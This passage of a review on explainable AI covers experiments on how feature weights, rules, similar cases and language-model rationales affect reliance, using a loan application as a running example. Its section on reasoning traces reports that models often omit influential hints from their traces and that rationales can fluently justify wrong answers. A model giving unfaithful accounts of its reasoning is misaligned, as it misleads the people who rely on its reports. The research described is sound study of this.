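| Savings of about $3,000 | 38% | 40% | −0.05 |
| No missed payment in six years | 30% | 50% | −0.51 |
| Total | | | +0.94 |

The weight of the debt payments is the natural logarithm of 0.45 ÷ 0.25, or 0.59. The odds of default before any evidence are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. A total weight of 0.94 multiplies these odds by about 2.56, raising them to 0.45, or a 31% risk.

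The total is positive, so the evidence favours default, but Lind will probably repay because most borrowers do. An officer who ignored the 15% starting point would overestimate the risk. Adding the weights can also mislead if the evidence overlaps. If borrowers in new jobs tend to have large debts, adding the weights for both partly counts the same thing twice.

An officer can use the weights to work out how much a disagreement would change the estimated risk. Le and colleagues let the person multiply each weight by the importance she gives it. In their example, a doctor examining a skin lesion ignores dense hair in the image by setting its importance to zero. If the loan officer thought Lind's short time in her job was irrelevant because Lind had moved to a safer employer, the officer could set its importance to zero too. The total would fall to 0.47 and the estimated risk to 22%, just above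 the bank's limit.

With only two outcomes, every weight for default is an equal weight against repayment, so a second table for repayment would contain the same numbers with the signs reversed. With three or more outcomes, the weights for one outcome do not determine the weights for the others, so seeing the evidence for each adds information.

In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) applied the method to skin cancer, with seven possible diagnoses. A doctor uploads an image and selects a diagnosis, and the tool displays visual features for and against it. The versions they built classified images about as accurately as the original neural networks. One version labels the features with medical terms such as "regular pigmentation". The other finds features by itself and labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", with example images, so a doctor would have to work out what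 each one means. Le and colleagues tested the models' accuracy but not whether doctors made better diagnoses.

### Conflicting experiments on evaluative AI

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 lay participants to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second saw the same weights without the prediction. The third, the evaluative group, could see the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

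| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Answers matching the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Answers matching the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others and took no longer. Compared with people who saw the prediction, it had lower overreliance (53% versus 74%) but higher underreliance (24% versus 18%).

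The two rows of matching answers show that the evaluative group relied on the model more selectively, as well as less often. People who saw the prediction agreed with the model only eight percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the evaluative group, the gap was 22 points. Hiding the prediction cannot explain this larger gap, because the gap was five points among people who saw evidence for a hidden prediction. Seeing evidence for every option seems to have helped participants notice when the model's evidence did not clearly support one option over the others. Some wrote that they had looked at the house itself because the evidence for two prices was equally strong.

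The result has limits. All three groups had slightly worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a participant would have got by always putting 50% on her preferred price. The share of wrong model predictions also favoured any method that reduces reliance. If the model had been right about 80% of the houses, and participants had agreed with its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, the group with predictions would have been right 71% of the time and the evaluative group 70%, even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction had found the correct price.

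Evidence can also mislead people who receive no recommendation. One house had sold for a high price, but all the evidence pointed to a medium price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. In a smaller follow-up study, in which 95 people explained their answers, everyone in the evaluative group chose medium.

Later in 2024, Kornowicz found no benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The model estimated the same probability and had a Brier score of 0.178 on its own.

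| Support | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI, which gave evidence on request, had the worst average score, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 63% of its participants opened the evidence on both sides for every case, and most of them opened the two sides within seconds of each other. When participants described how they had decided, those with any kind of AI support mentioned fewer facts about the person than those without it. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that they had left some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

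The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Facts per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per participant | 12 | 4 |
| Model right | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence in the evaluative group | Evidence for one option visible from the start | Nothing visible until requested |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The number of possible answers may matter most. In Le and colleagues' study, only the evaluative group received information about the two other prices. In Kornowicz's task, evidence for a high income was also evidence against a low one, so the group given both the model's estimate and the evidence saw everything the evaluative group saw. The evaluative group did not see the estimate, which was already a percentage, and had to work out their own percentage from a list of up to 20 positive and negative factors.

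Participants also had less room to improve, since those without help were already nearly as accurate as the model, and 44% of them did better than it. The model was right more often than in the house price experiment, so participants could gain less by avoiding its mistakes. With only four cases per person, individual scores varied widely. Kornowicz recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so he could have missed a small improvement like the one Le and colleagues found. However, his evaluative group did worse than the group with estimate and evidence, so there is no sign that he missed a benefit.

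Kornowicz offers other explanations. He considers judging income more objective than sorting house prices into three classes, and he suspects that showing the evidence for a low price first may have influenced Le and colleagues' participants. He also added text written by a language model because people in his pretest had struggled with bar charts. The buttons for requesting evidence probably did not help, since people who saw the same evidence without asking for it scored better on average, though not significantly.

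Together, the experiments support evaluative AI mainly when people choose among several options and the model is often wrong. Even with two possible answers, arguments for both sides may help if they contain different information. Written arguments can do this by drawing on different facts, whereas the weights for one answer are just the weights for the other with their signs reversed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people accepted fewer of a language model's mistakes after reading why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

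### Clinicians and a graph of risk

Both experiments used lay people, although Miller had experts in mind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* follows a team in Norway that spent 18 months developing an AI system for a hospital. The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists can usually diagnose this movement disorder with confidence only when a child is one or two years old.

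The developers expected clinicians to want an explanation of how the model worked. When asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the second infant, the model estimated a 1% risk, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

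The team also watched three clinicians disagree about another infant. The one who saw signs of the disorder explained almost nothing and replayed a ten-second clip until the others saw them too. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video. When the system gave the third infant an 8% risk, Hanne went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and found a clenched fist. She knew that a clenched fist is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

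The graph only partly follows Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. It lets clinicians examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion, but it does not list evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the system still gives an overall estimate. The graph also fits how clinicians already settle disagreements, by looking at the same few seconds together.

Nine infants took part, and the clinicians saw each estimate only after they had decided on further care. They broadly agreed with the system in eight cases. For the other infant, it estimated a 76% risk where they had judged the risk to be low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely. The researchers did not measure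 whether the graph made the clinicians' judgments more accurate, and a persuasive wrong estimate could have led to the same extra checks. But the graph gave Hanne something specific to examine, so she did not accept or dismiss the estimate outright.

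## Explanations by feature weights, rules and similar cases

Feature weights, rules and similar cases explain advice without naming an alternative. All three resemble part of how people reason, but each leaves a different part of the reasoning to the reader.

### How systems produce these explanations

SHAP weights are easiest to calculate for a model with only two inputs. Suppose the bank's model used only existing debts and time in the current job, and gave these estimates for Nora Lind:

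| What the model knows about Lind | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 15% |
| Debts only | 20% |
| Time in job only | 17% |
| Both | 30% |

When an input is missing, SHAP averages the model's estimates over other applicants' values for that input. Lind's debts add 5 points if SHAP counts them first (20 − 15) and 13 points if it counts them second (30 − 17), so their weight is the average, 9. Her short time in the job adds 2 points if counted first and 10 if counted second, so its weight is 6. The two weights add up to the 15-point difference between the average applicant and Lind.

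If Lind had been in her job longer but had the same debts, the estimate would fall by about ten points. A loan officer who sees "+6" for time in the job might expect it to fall by only six. Eight of Lind's 15 points arise because she has both problems at once, and the weights don't show this because they split the eight equally between the two inputs.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. For text inputs, designers usually show them by highlighting words.

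CHIRPS, an algorithm for finding rules, works on models that combine many decision trees. It follows the case through each tree and collects the conditions that matter most. It also calculates how much less precise the rule would be without each condition. The precision of Lind's rule might fall from 96% to 80% without the condition about debts, but only to 91% without the one about the term.

Finding similar cases requires a measure of distance. The simplest method turns every application into a list of numbers and picks the past applications whose numbers are closest. Casolin and colleagues instead counted two images as similar if they produced similar activity in a late layer of a neural network.

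### What the reader has to infer

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, match the three styles to the three forms of inference:

| Style | Inference | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Induction | The pattern in the cases, and a judgment on whether the new case fits it |
| Feature weights | Abduction | A reason why the inputs with large weights would matter |
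| Rule | Deduction | A judgment on whether the rule is sound |

A rule seems to require the least reasoning from the officer, who can check that Lind meets the three conditions and conclude that the system advises rejection. But to judge whether Lind will repay, the officer needs to know whether the rule is a good one, and the rule provides no evidence of that beyond its record of matching the model.

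The matching of explanations to forms of inference is also loose. In an experiment with online reviews, Cau and colleagues classified highlighted words as abductive and a list of the most influential words as deductive, although LIME had produced both. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, an experiment on stock trading, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues used a table of SHAP weights as the abductive explanation and a rule as the deductive one. The results of both experiments are therefore better evidence about these particular displays than about forms of inference.

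### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) discussed several experiments that had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help. People could therefore improve just by accepting more of its advice, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

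They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. In the third, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the test questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so copying the AI was not enough to get it.

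On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation. In all three tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

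Book reviews were an exception. Highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, so they saw the AI make obvious mistakes. More of them than in the other tasks said they mostly ignored the AI.

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations closer to what a person would give. LIME picks out scattered words, so one of the researchers marked a short, convincing phrase in the reviews for each possible judgment. Among participants judging beer reviews, 53% found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's. The human explanations did not make their decisions significantly more accurate or help them recognise wrong advice.

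Another version highlighted evidence for both judgments whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve; doubting the AI helped only if they could find the right answer themselves.

The display may have encouraged participants to accept the advice. The highlighting was on the review itself, so they saw the AI's reasons before forming a view. When describing how they used the explanations, 29 participants mentioned reading faster and 17 mentioned checking the AI's reasoning.

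### Similar cases with known outcomes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide to overrule an AI by asking 26 participants to think aloud. Half judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Participants judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with the AI's advice. For eight cases the advice came with LIME feature weights, and for the other eight it came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

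| Correct decisions | Alone | Advice with feature weights | Advice with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants who saw similar cases as explanations did better than they or the AI did alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = .04) and marginal for income (p = .07). Nobody received advice without an explanation, so the advice itself may account for some of the improvement. But participants who saw feature weights received the same kind of advice and gained little, because they also followed it more often when it was wrong.

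Chen and colleagues explain the difference by three kinds of intuition that led people to reject advice. The first is about the outcome. One participant ignored the AI's prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Feature weights seemed to weaken such intuitions. One person complained that highlighted words made them "think less". In eight cases, participants gave up a correct judgment about income after seeing weights. In five of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI.

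People also had intuitions about features, such as which jobs pay well, but these were hard to compare with numerical weights. A participant might agree that age affects income but have no idea how large its weight should be, and some rejected correct advice because they disagreed with a minor weight. Similar cases let them reason more freely. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography and the two similar ones, both of professors, mentioned sophisticated art venues.

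The remaining intuition concerned the AI's limits. If participants saw that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, they had a strong reason to doubt it. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 13 out of 15 times if the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. Otherwise they kept it 11 out of 23 times, not much more often than with feature weights (13 out of 31). The warning was also reliable, since the AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its advice was right. Much of the benefit of similar cases therefore seems to have come from seeing the AI's earlier mistakes, which feature weights do not show.

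Participants did not recognise which style helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven made better decisions with similar cases.

### A less favourable result with photographs of birds

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, with a reference image for each species. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw highlighting produced by SHAP, the two most similar training images, or similar images with highlighting. The similar images had no labels, so that each style would contain roughly the same information.

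None of the explanations improved final accuracy, which was 66.9% with the suggestion alone and between 63.4% and 65.5% with an explanation. Examples raised RAIR compared with feature weights and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both comparisons combine the two groups that saw similar images.

Chen and colleagues did not calculate RAIR or RSR, so the first two rows below are calculated from their counts of first and final decisions, added up over both tasks. The last column is RAIR minus the share of right answers that people gave up (100% − RSR). A larger number means people distinguished better between right and wrong advice.

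| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: feature weights | 71% | 42% | 13 |
| Chen and colleagues: similar cases | 62% | 63% | 25 |
| Casolin and colleagues: none | 41% | 89% | 30 |
| Casolin and colleagues: feature weights | 33% | 84% | 17 |
| Casolin and colleagues: similar images | 49% | 79% | 28 |
| Casolin and colleagues: both | 50% | 73% | 23 |

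The results of the two experiments are more similar than they seem. In both, people distinguished right from wrong advice better with similar cases than with feature weights, by 11 or 12 points. Neither team tested this difference for significance, and the numbers in the first experiment are small. In the bird experiment, people did no better with similar images than with the suggestion alone. Chen and colleagues could not make that comparison.

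Compared with feature weights, similar cases made people give up fewer right answers in the first experiment but slightly more in the second, although the second difference was not significant on its own. The AI's accuracy cannot explain this reversal, since the AI was right 62.5% of the time in one experiment and 58% in the other, and participants in both were right about 60% of the time alone.

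Expertise is harder to rule out because most of the 26 people who thought aloud had experience with machine learning, so they may have known what to conclude from an AI's mistakes. Chen and colleagues found no effect of background, but they had too few participants to detect a modest one. Skill at the task does not seem to protect people from being misled. In the bird experiment, examples affected RAIR and RSR only among participants who did well alone. Casolin and colleagues also cite an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled when similar images matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

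Thinking aloud probably made people pay more attention, which may have helped them use similar cases. But the same people also thought aloud about feature weights and still accepted more wrong advice.

The labels and the kind of task are the most likely explanation. An AI often confuses two species because they look alike, so images of the wrong species will resemble the bird in the photograph. Without labels, these images make the wrong suggestion look more plausible. In a second part of the bird experiment, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, they guessed it correctly 33.6 percentage points more often with similar images than with highlighting. The images made the AI's suggestion clearer, but participants could not see whether the AI had been right about those images.

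Other experiments mostly fit this account. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found no advantage of examples over feature weights, but their study showed only examples that the model had classified correctly. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiments, by contrast, similar plates helped people reject wrong advice. People may also become suspicious when the "similar" cases visibly differ from the one they are judging. None of these teams tested the account directly by comparing the same examples with and without the AI's mistakes.

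A bank could do this for Lind's application by showing what the system would have advised for Applicants A, B and C. If the system would have advised rejecting all three, the officer would see that it was right about A and B but wrong about C, who repaid. However, the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to. If it followed the system's advice, it would have few examples of the system wrongly advising rejection.

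### Persuasive examples and confident advice

Cau and colleagues found that similar cases can be very persuasive. They asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to classify an online review as good, average or bad. Each person made one decision and saw the AI's answer with no explanation, three similar cases, highlighting or a deductive explanation. For digits, the deductive explanation was a description in words. The researchers also estimated the AI's uncertainty but did not tell participants.

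When people identified digits, those who saw similar cases agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no explanation, whether or not the AI was certain. When the AI was certain but wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about an eighth of those of the group without explanations. All the similar digits belonged to the class the AI had chosen, so someone unsure whether a digit was a 4 or a 9 might see three 4s with the same shape and no 9s.

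In both tasks, highlighting made people agree with the AI less often when it was certain and more often when it was uncertain, compared with no explanation. With reviews, all three styles increased agreement when the AI was uncertain, but the explanation style had no significant effect on accuracy.

These results are tentative because each style had its own digits and reviews, with only one digit or review for each combination of style, difficulty, AI uncertainty and correctness. A difference between styles could therefore come from an unusually confusing digit.

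Researchers have tested rules less than feature weights. In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules and examples in a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Cau and colleagues report that both made people more likely to follow the advice than no explanation did. Examples were slightly more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant.

Rules and feature weights did better in the stock-trading experiment. Cau and colleagues asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to make four decisions about buying or selling shares, one with each type of explanation and one with none. Each time, participants saw price charts, five technical indicators, and the AI's prediction and confidence. When the AI's confidence was high, they made more correct decisions with feature weights or rules than with similar cases, and agreed with the AI more often when it was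 right.

Weights and rules seem to have produced this result by helping participants choose which confident predictions to follow, at least compared with similar cases. Simply accepting more predictions would not have made participants more accurate, because half of the predictions were wrong, even when the AI displayed a confidence of 75% to 90%. The similar cases may also have been unusually unhelpful. They showed the same indicators and the AI's predictions for three past dates, but not what happened to the price afterwards. Novices who could not interpret today's indicators had little chance of interpreting those from past dates.

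More recent evidence does not settle whether feature weights improve judgment or just increase acceptance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 242 people from their study of loan applications and another of job applications. They compared feature weights with rules in the first study and with summaries of the model's general behaviour in the second. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with feature weights. High AI confidence had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.83. These results measure only acceptance, because when the AI is right, a correct decision is one that follows its advice. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature weights reduced overreliance for some participants and increased it for others, depending on how much they enjoyed effortful thinking.

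## Written rationales and reasoning traces from language models

Readers have less to work out from a written rationale than from feature weights, rules or similar cases, because the rationale connects the facts to the conclusion for them. It usually gives a few causes in ordinary words, so it has most of the features that Miller found in everyday explanations. A language model can write such a rationale for almost any answer, regardless of how the answer came about.

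### Reasons for any answer

The written rationale for rejecting Nora Lind's application relied mostly on true facts about her. From the same facts, a language model could argue for approval:

> The bank should approve this application. Ms Lind has not missed a payment in six years, which suggests she takes her debts seriously. Her debt payments take up only about a quarter of her pre-tax income, and she has savings for an emergency. She started her job recently, but a van would let her take on more work, which should make the new payments easier to afford.

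The claim about extra work is a guess, but this text sounds as reasonable as the one for rejection. The loan officer can't learn from either text how the credit model calculated 31%.

To prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why an answer to a factual question was correct, once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. It produced a fluent paragraph each time. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, the explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and those of wrong answers 5.51.

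Language models usually give reasons even when nobody asks for them. Kim and colleagues think this is because developers train the models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. They stress that these reasons need not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. In some cases the reasons cannot have contributed to the answer, because the model wrote them afterwards. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, told a language model to predict whether a student would pass a class and then explain the prediction. The explanation might still mention the considerations that mattered, but this procedure does not ensure that it does.

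When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine treated at least some of its responses as a fairly faithful account of how it had found the answer. Step-by-step solutions and links to sources encouraged this belief. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected it, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

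### What a reasoning trace leaves out

A model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, so the trace, unlike a later rationale, can influence the answer. Developers use traces mainly because working through a problem in steps makes models more accurate. A trace is therefore more likely than a later rationale to be faithful, but it may still omit what decided the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced a model's answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign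 of completeness. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not apply to later ones.

In a bank, the hint might be a note in Lind's file in which a colleague of the loan officer calls Lind "a bit risky". The note could influence a model that then writes a trace discussing only Lind's debts and job. The loan officer would think the model had independently confirmed the colleague's suspicion.

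Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) also point out in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show users a shortened version of the original trace. Even if the original were faithful, the shortened version could leave out a doubt or a rejected alternative that would have made the reader more careful.

### Following right and wrong answers

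The main experiment by Kim and colleagues measured how explanations affect decisions. In it, 308 people in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional language model called Theta and did not know that it was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

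| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With answers alone, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

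Explanations significantly increased agreement with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, which is why overall accuracy rose slightly, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, though most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. However, people who click may be more careful anyway. The sources in this study were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a chatbot cites.

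Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28.2% did if there was. The figures were similar when Theta was wrong (65.3% and 27.6%), so explanations discouraged follow-up questions even when people most needed to ask them.

Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance even when people could learn from feedback. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Participants made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and learned after each one whether they had been correct. Those who read a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but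 they were not significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

### Rejecting early-stage proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators with relevant experience screened 48 real proposals, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The work also circulated as *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), co-written by staff of MIT Solve, which runs innovation challenges.

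Lane and colleagues found that people evaluating proposals with AI support moved towards the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Those who also saw rationales followed the recommendations more often than those who saw recommendations alone, but their decisions were no better. Evaluators were more likely to agree with the AI when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The study also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional, high-potential proposals more often.

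*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a later account by the technology firm Okoone, reports that the decisions were judged against a benchmark set by four experts. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but recommendations with rationales did not, because evaluators rejected more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Lane and colleagues describe both kinds of AI support as better than none. The two accounts therefore differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions at all, but in both, adding rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

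The harm from following a wrong rejection depends on the task. A fraud investigator may accept stopping a few honest transactions. An organisation looking for unusual ideas loses more when it rejects a good one, and may never find out. Okoone suggests, drawing on the researchers, that people also find rejection easier to justify when they are uncertain, because it commits them to nothing. A written rationale gives them a ready-made justification.

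### Length and persuasive wording

Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated how often a language model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

Chen, Gao and Liang found no such effect of length. Participants agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw one line of reasoning leading to its recommendation or three. The two results may be compatible, because the shorter version already contained a complete argument and the longer one added two more routes to the same conclusion. The researchers also measured decisions rather than confidence, and people can become more confident in a decision without changing it.

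More persuasive wording also did not increase reliance further. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The predictions were almost always the same across styles, so readers could not use the style to judge whether the AI was right.

| Explanation | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | Participants who did better than the AI |
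|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral | Significantly higher (p = .03) | 31.2% |
| Persuasive | Marginally higher (p < .09) | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive | Not significantly higher | 23.8% |

The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language. People took longer to decide after reading them, perhaps because they found the style suspicious. The share of people who did better than the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. Only the neutral style clearly increased reliance, which suggests that an explanation does not need persuasive language to influence people.

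Accurate explanations may even be less persuasive than inaccurate ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Danry and colleagues found that people changed their minds about misinformation more often after reading deceptive explanations than after reading honest ones. A possible reason is that a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds most plausible, whether or not it is true. A bank's language model would not normally be intended to deceive anyone, but its rationale for wrong advice can also include plausible falsehoods if nobody checks it against the facts.

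### Knowledge that only the reader has

A person can improve on an AI's advice when she knows something the AI does not. For instance, the loan officer may have heard from Lind's employer that Lind has just received a permanent contract. Chen, Gao and Liang tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged each new candidate before and after seeing a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI saw the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest influence on the correct answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be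 more accurate than people with two ratings but less accurate than people with all three.

One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups also saw a tidied version of the model's reasoning trace, either brief or extensive, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
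| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first 20 to the next 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used the extra rating, since they became more accurate and agreed with the AI less often. But those who read the AI's reasoning agreed with it significantly more, and gained significantly less accuracy, than those who did not. This happened even though they had already made their own decisions and knew what the AI was missing.

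The difference of two or three points in accuracy probably overstates how much knowledge went unused. During the first 20 decisions, the AI was better than the participants, so following it more closely made people slightly more accurate. That higher starting accuracy would leave a smaller gain later, even if they used the extra rating just as well. But the higher agreement during the last 20 decisions still suggests that some knowledge went unused, because by then participants had better information than the AI.

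All the displayed reasoning led to the AI's recommendation, and none of it discussed personality fit. It gave participants more to read about education and experience without helping them decide how much the missing rating should count. The ratings also came from an artificial formula. An experienced recruiter might rely more on an impression from an interview than participants did on a number on a screen.

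### Mistakes in the reasoning

If readers examined a model's reasoning step by step, they could reject an answer that rested on a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice such mistakes. They used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, in which a model judged an action acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added a detail that was not in the scenario.

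Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
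| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but well under half of the missing steps. Contradictions are visible in the text, and participants could check invented details against the picture, but to notice a missing step they had to think of it themselves. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common mistake in unaltered explanations from six models. Participants may have noticed more errors than people would in ordinary use, because the researchers asked them directly whether there was an error.

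A rationale for rejecting Lind could have the same weakness if it left out her six years without a missed payment. Every sentence in it might be true, and the loan officer would notice the omission only if she already knew Lind's payment record or looked it up.

A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error but did not change their agreement or trust. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = .82), and people who reported an error tended to score lower on both. Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a judgment examine the reasoning less, but noticing an error could also lead people to disagree. Participants answered the question about errors first, which may have influenced their later answers.

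Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of contradictions on factual questions. Of their 12 explanations for wrong answers, three happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not, a significant difference. This comparison rests on only three self-contradictory explanations, and the questions they answered may have differed from the others in other ways.

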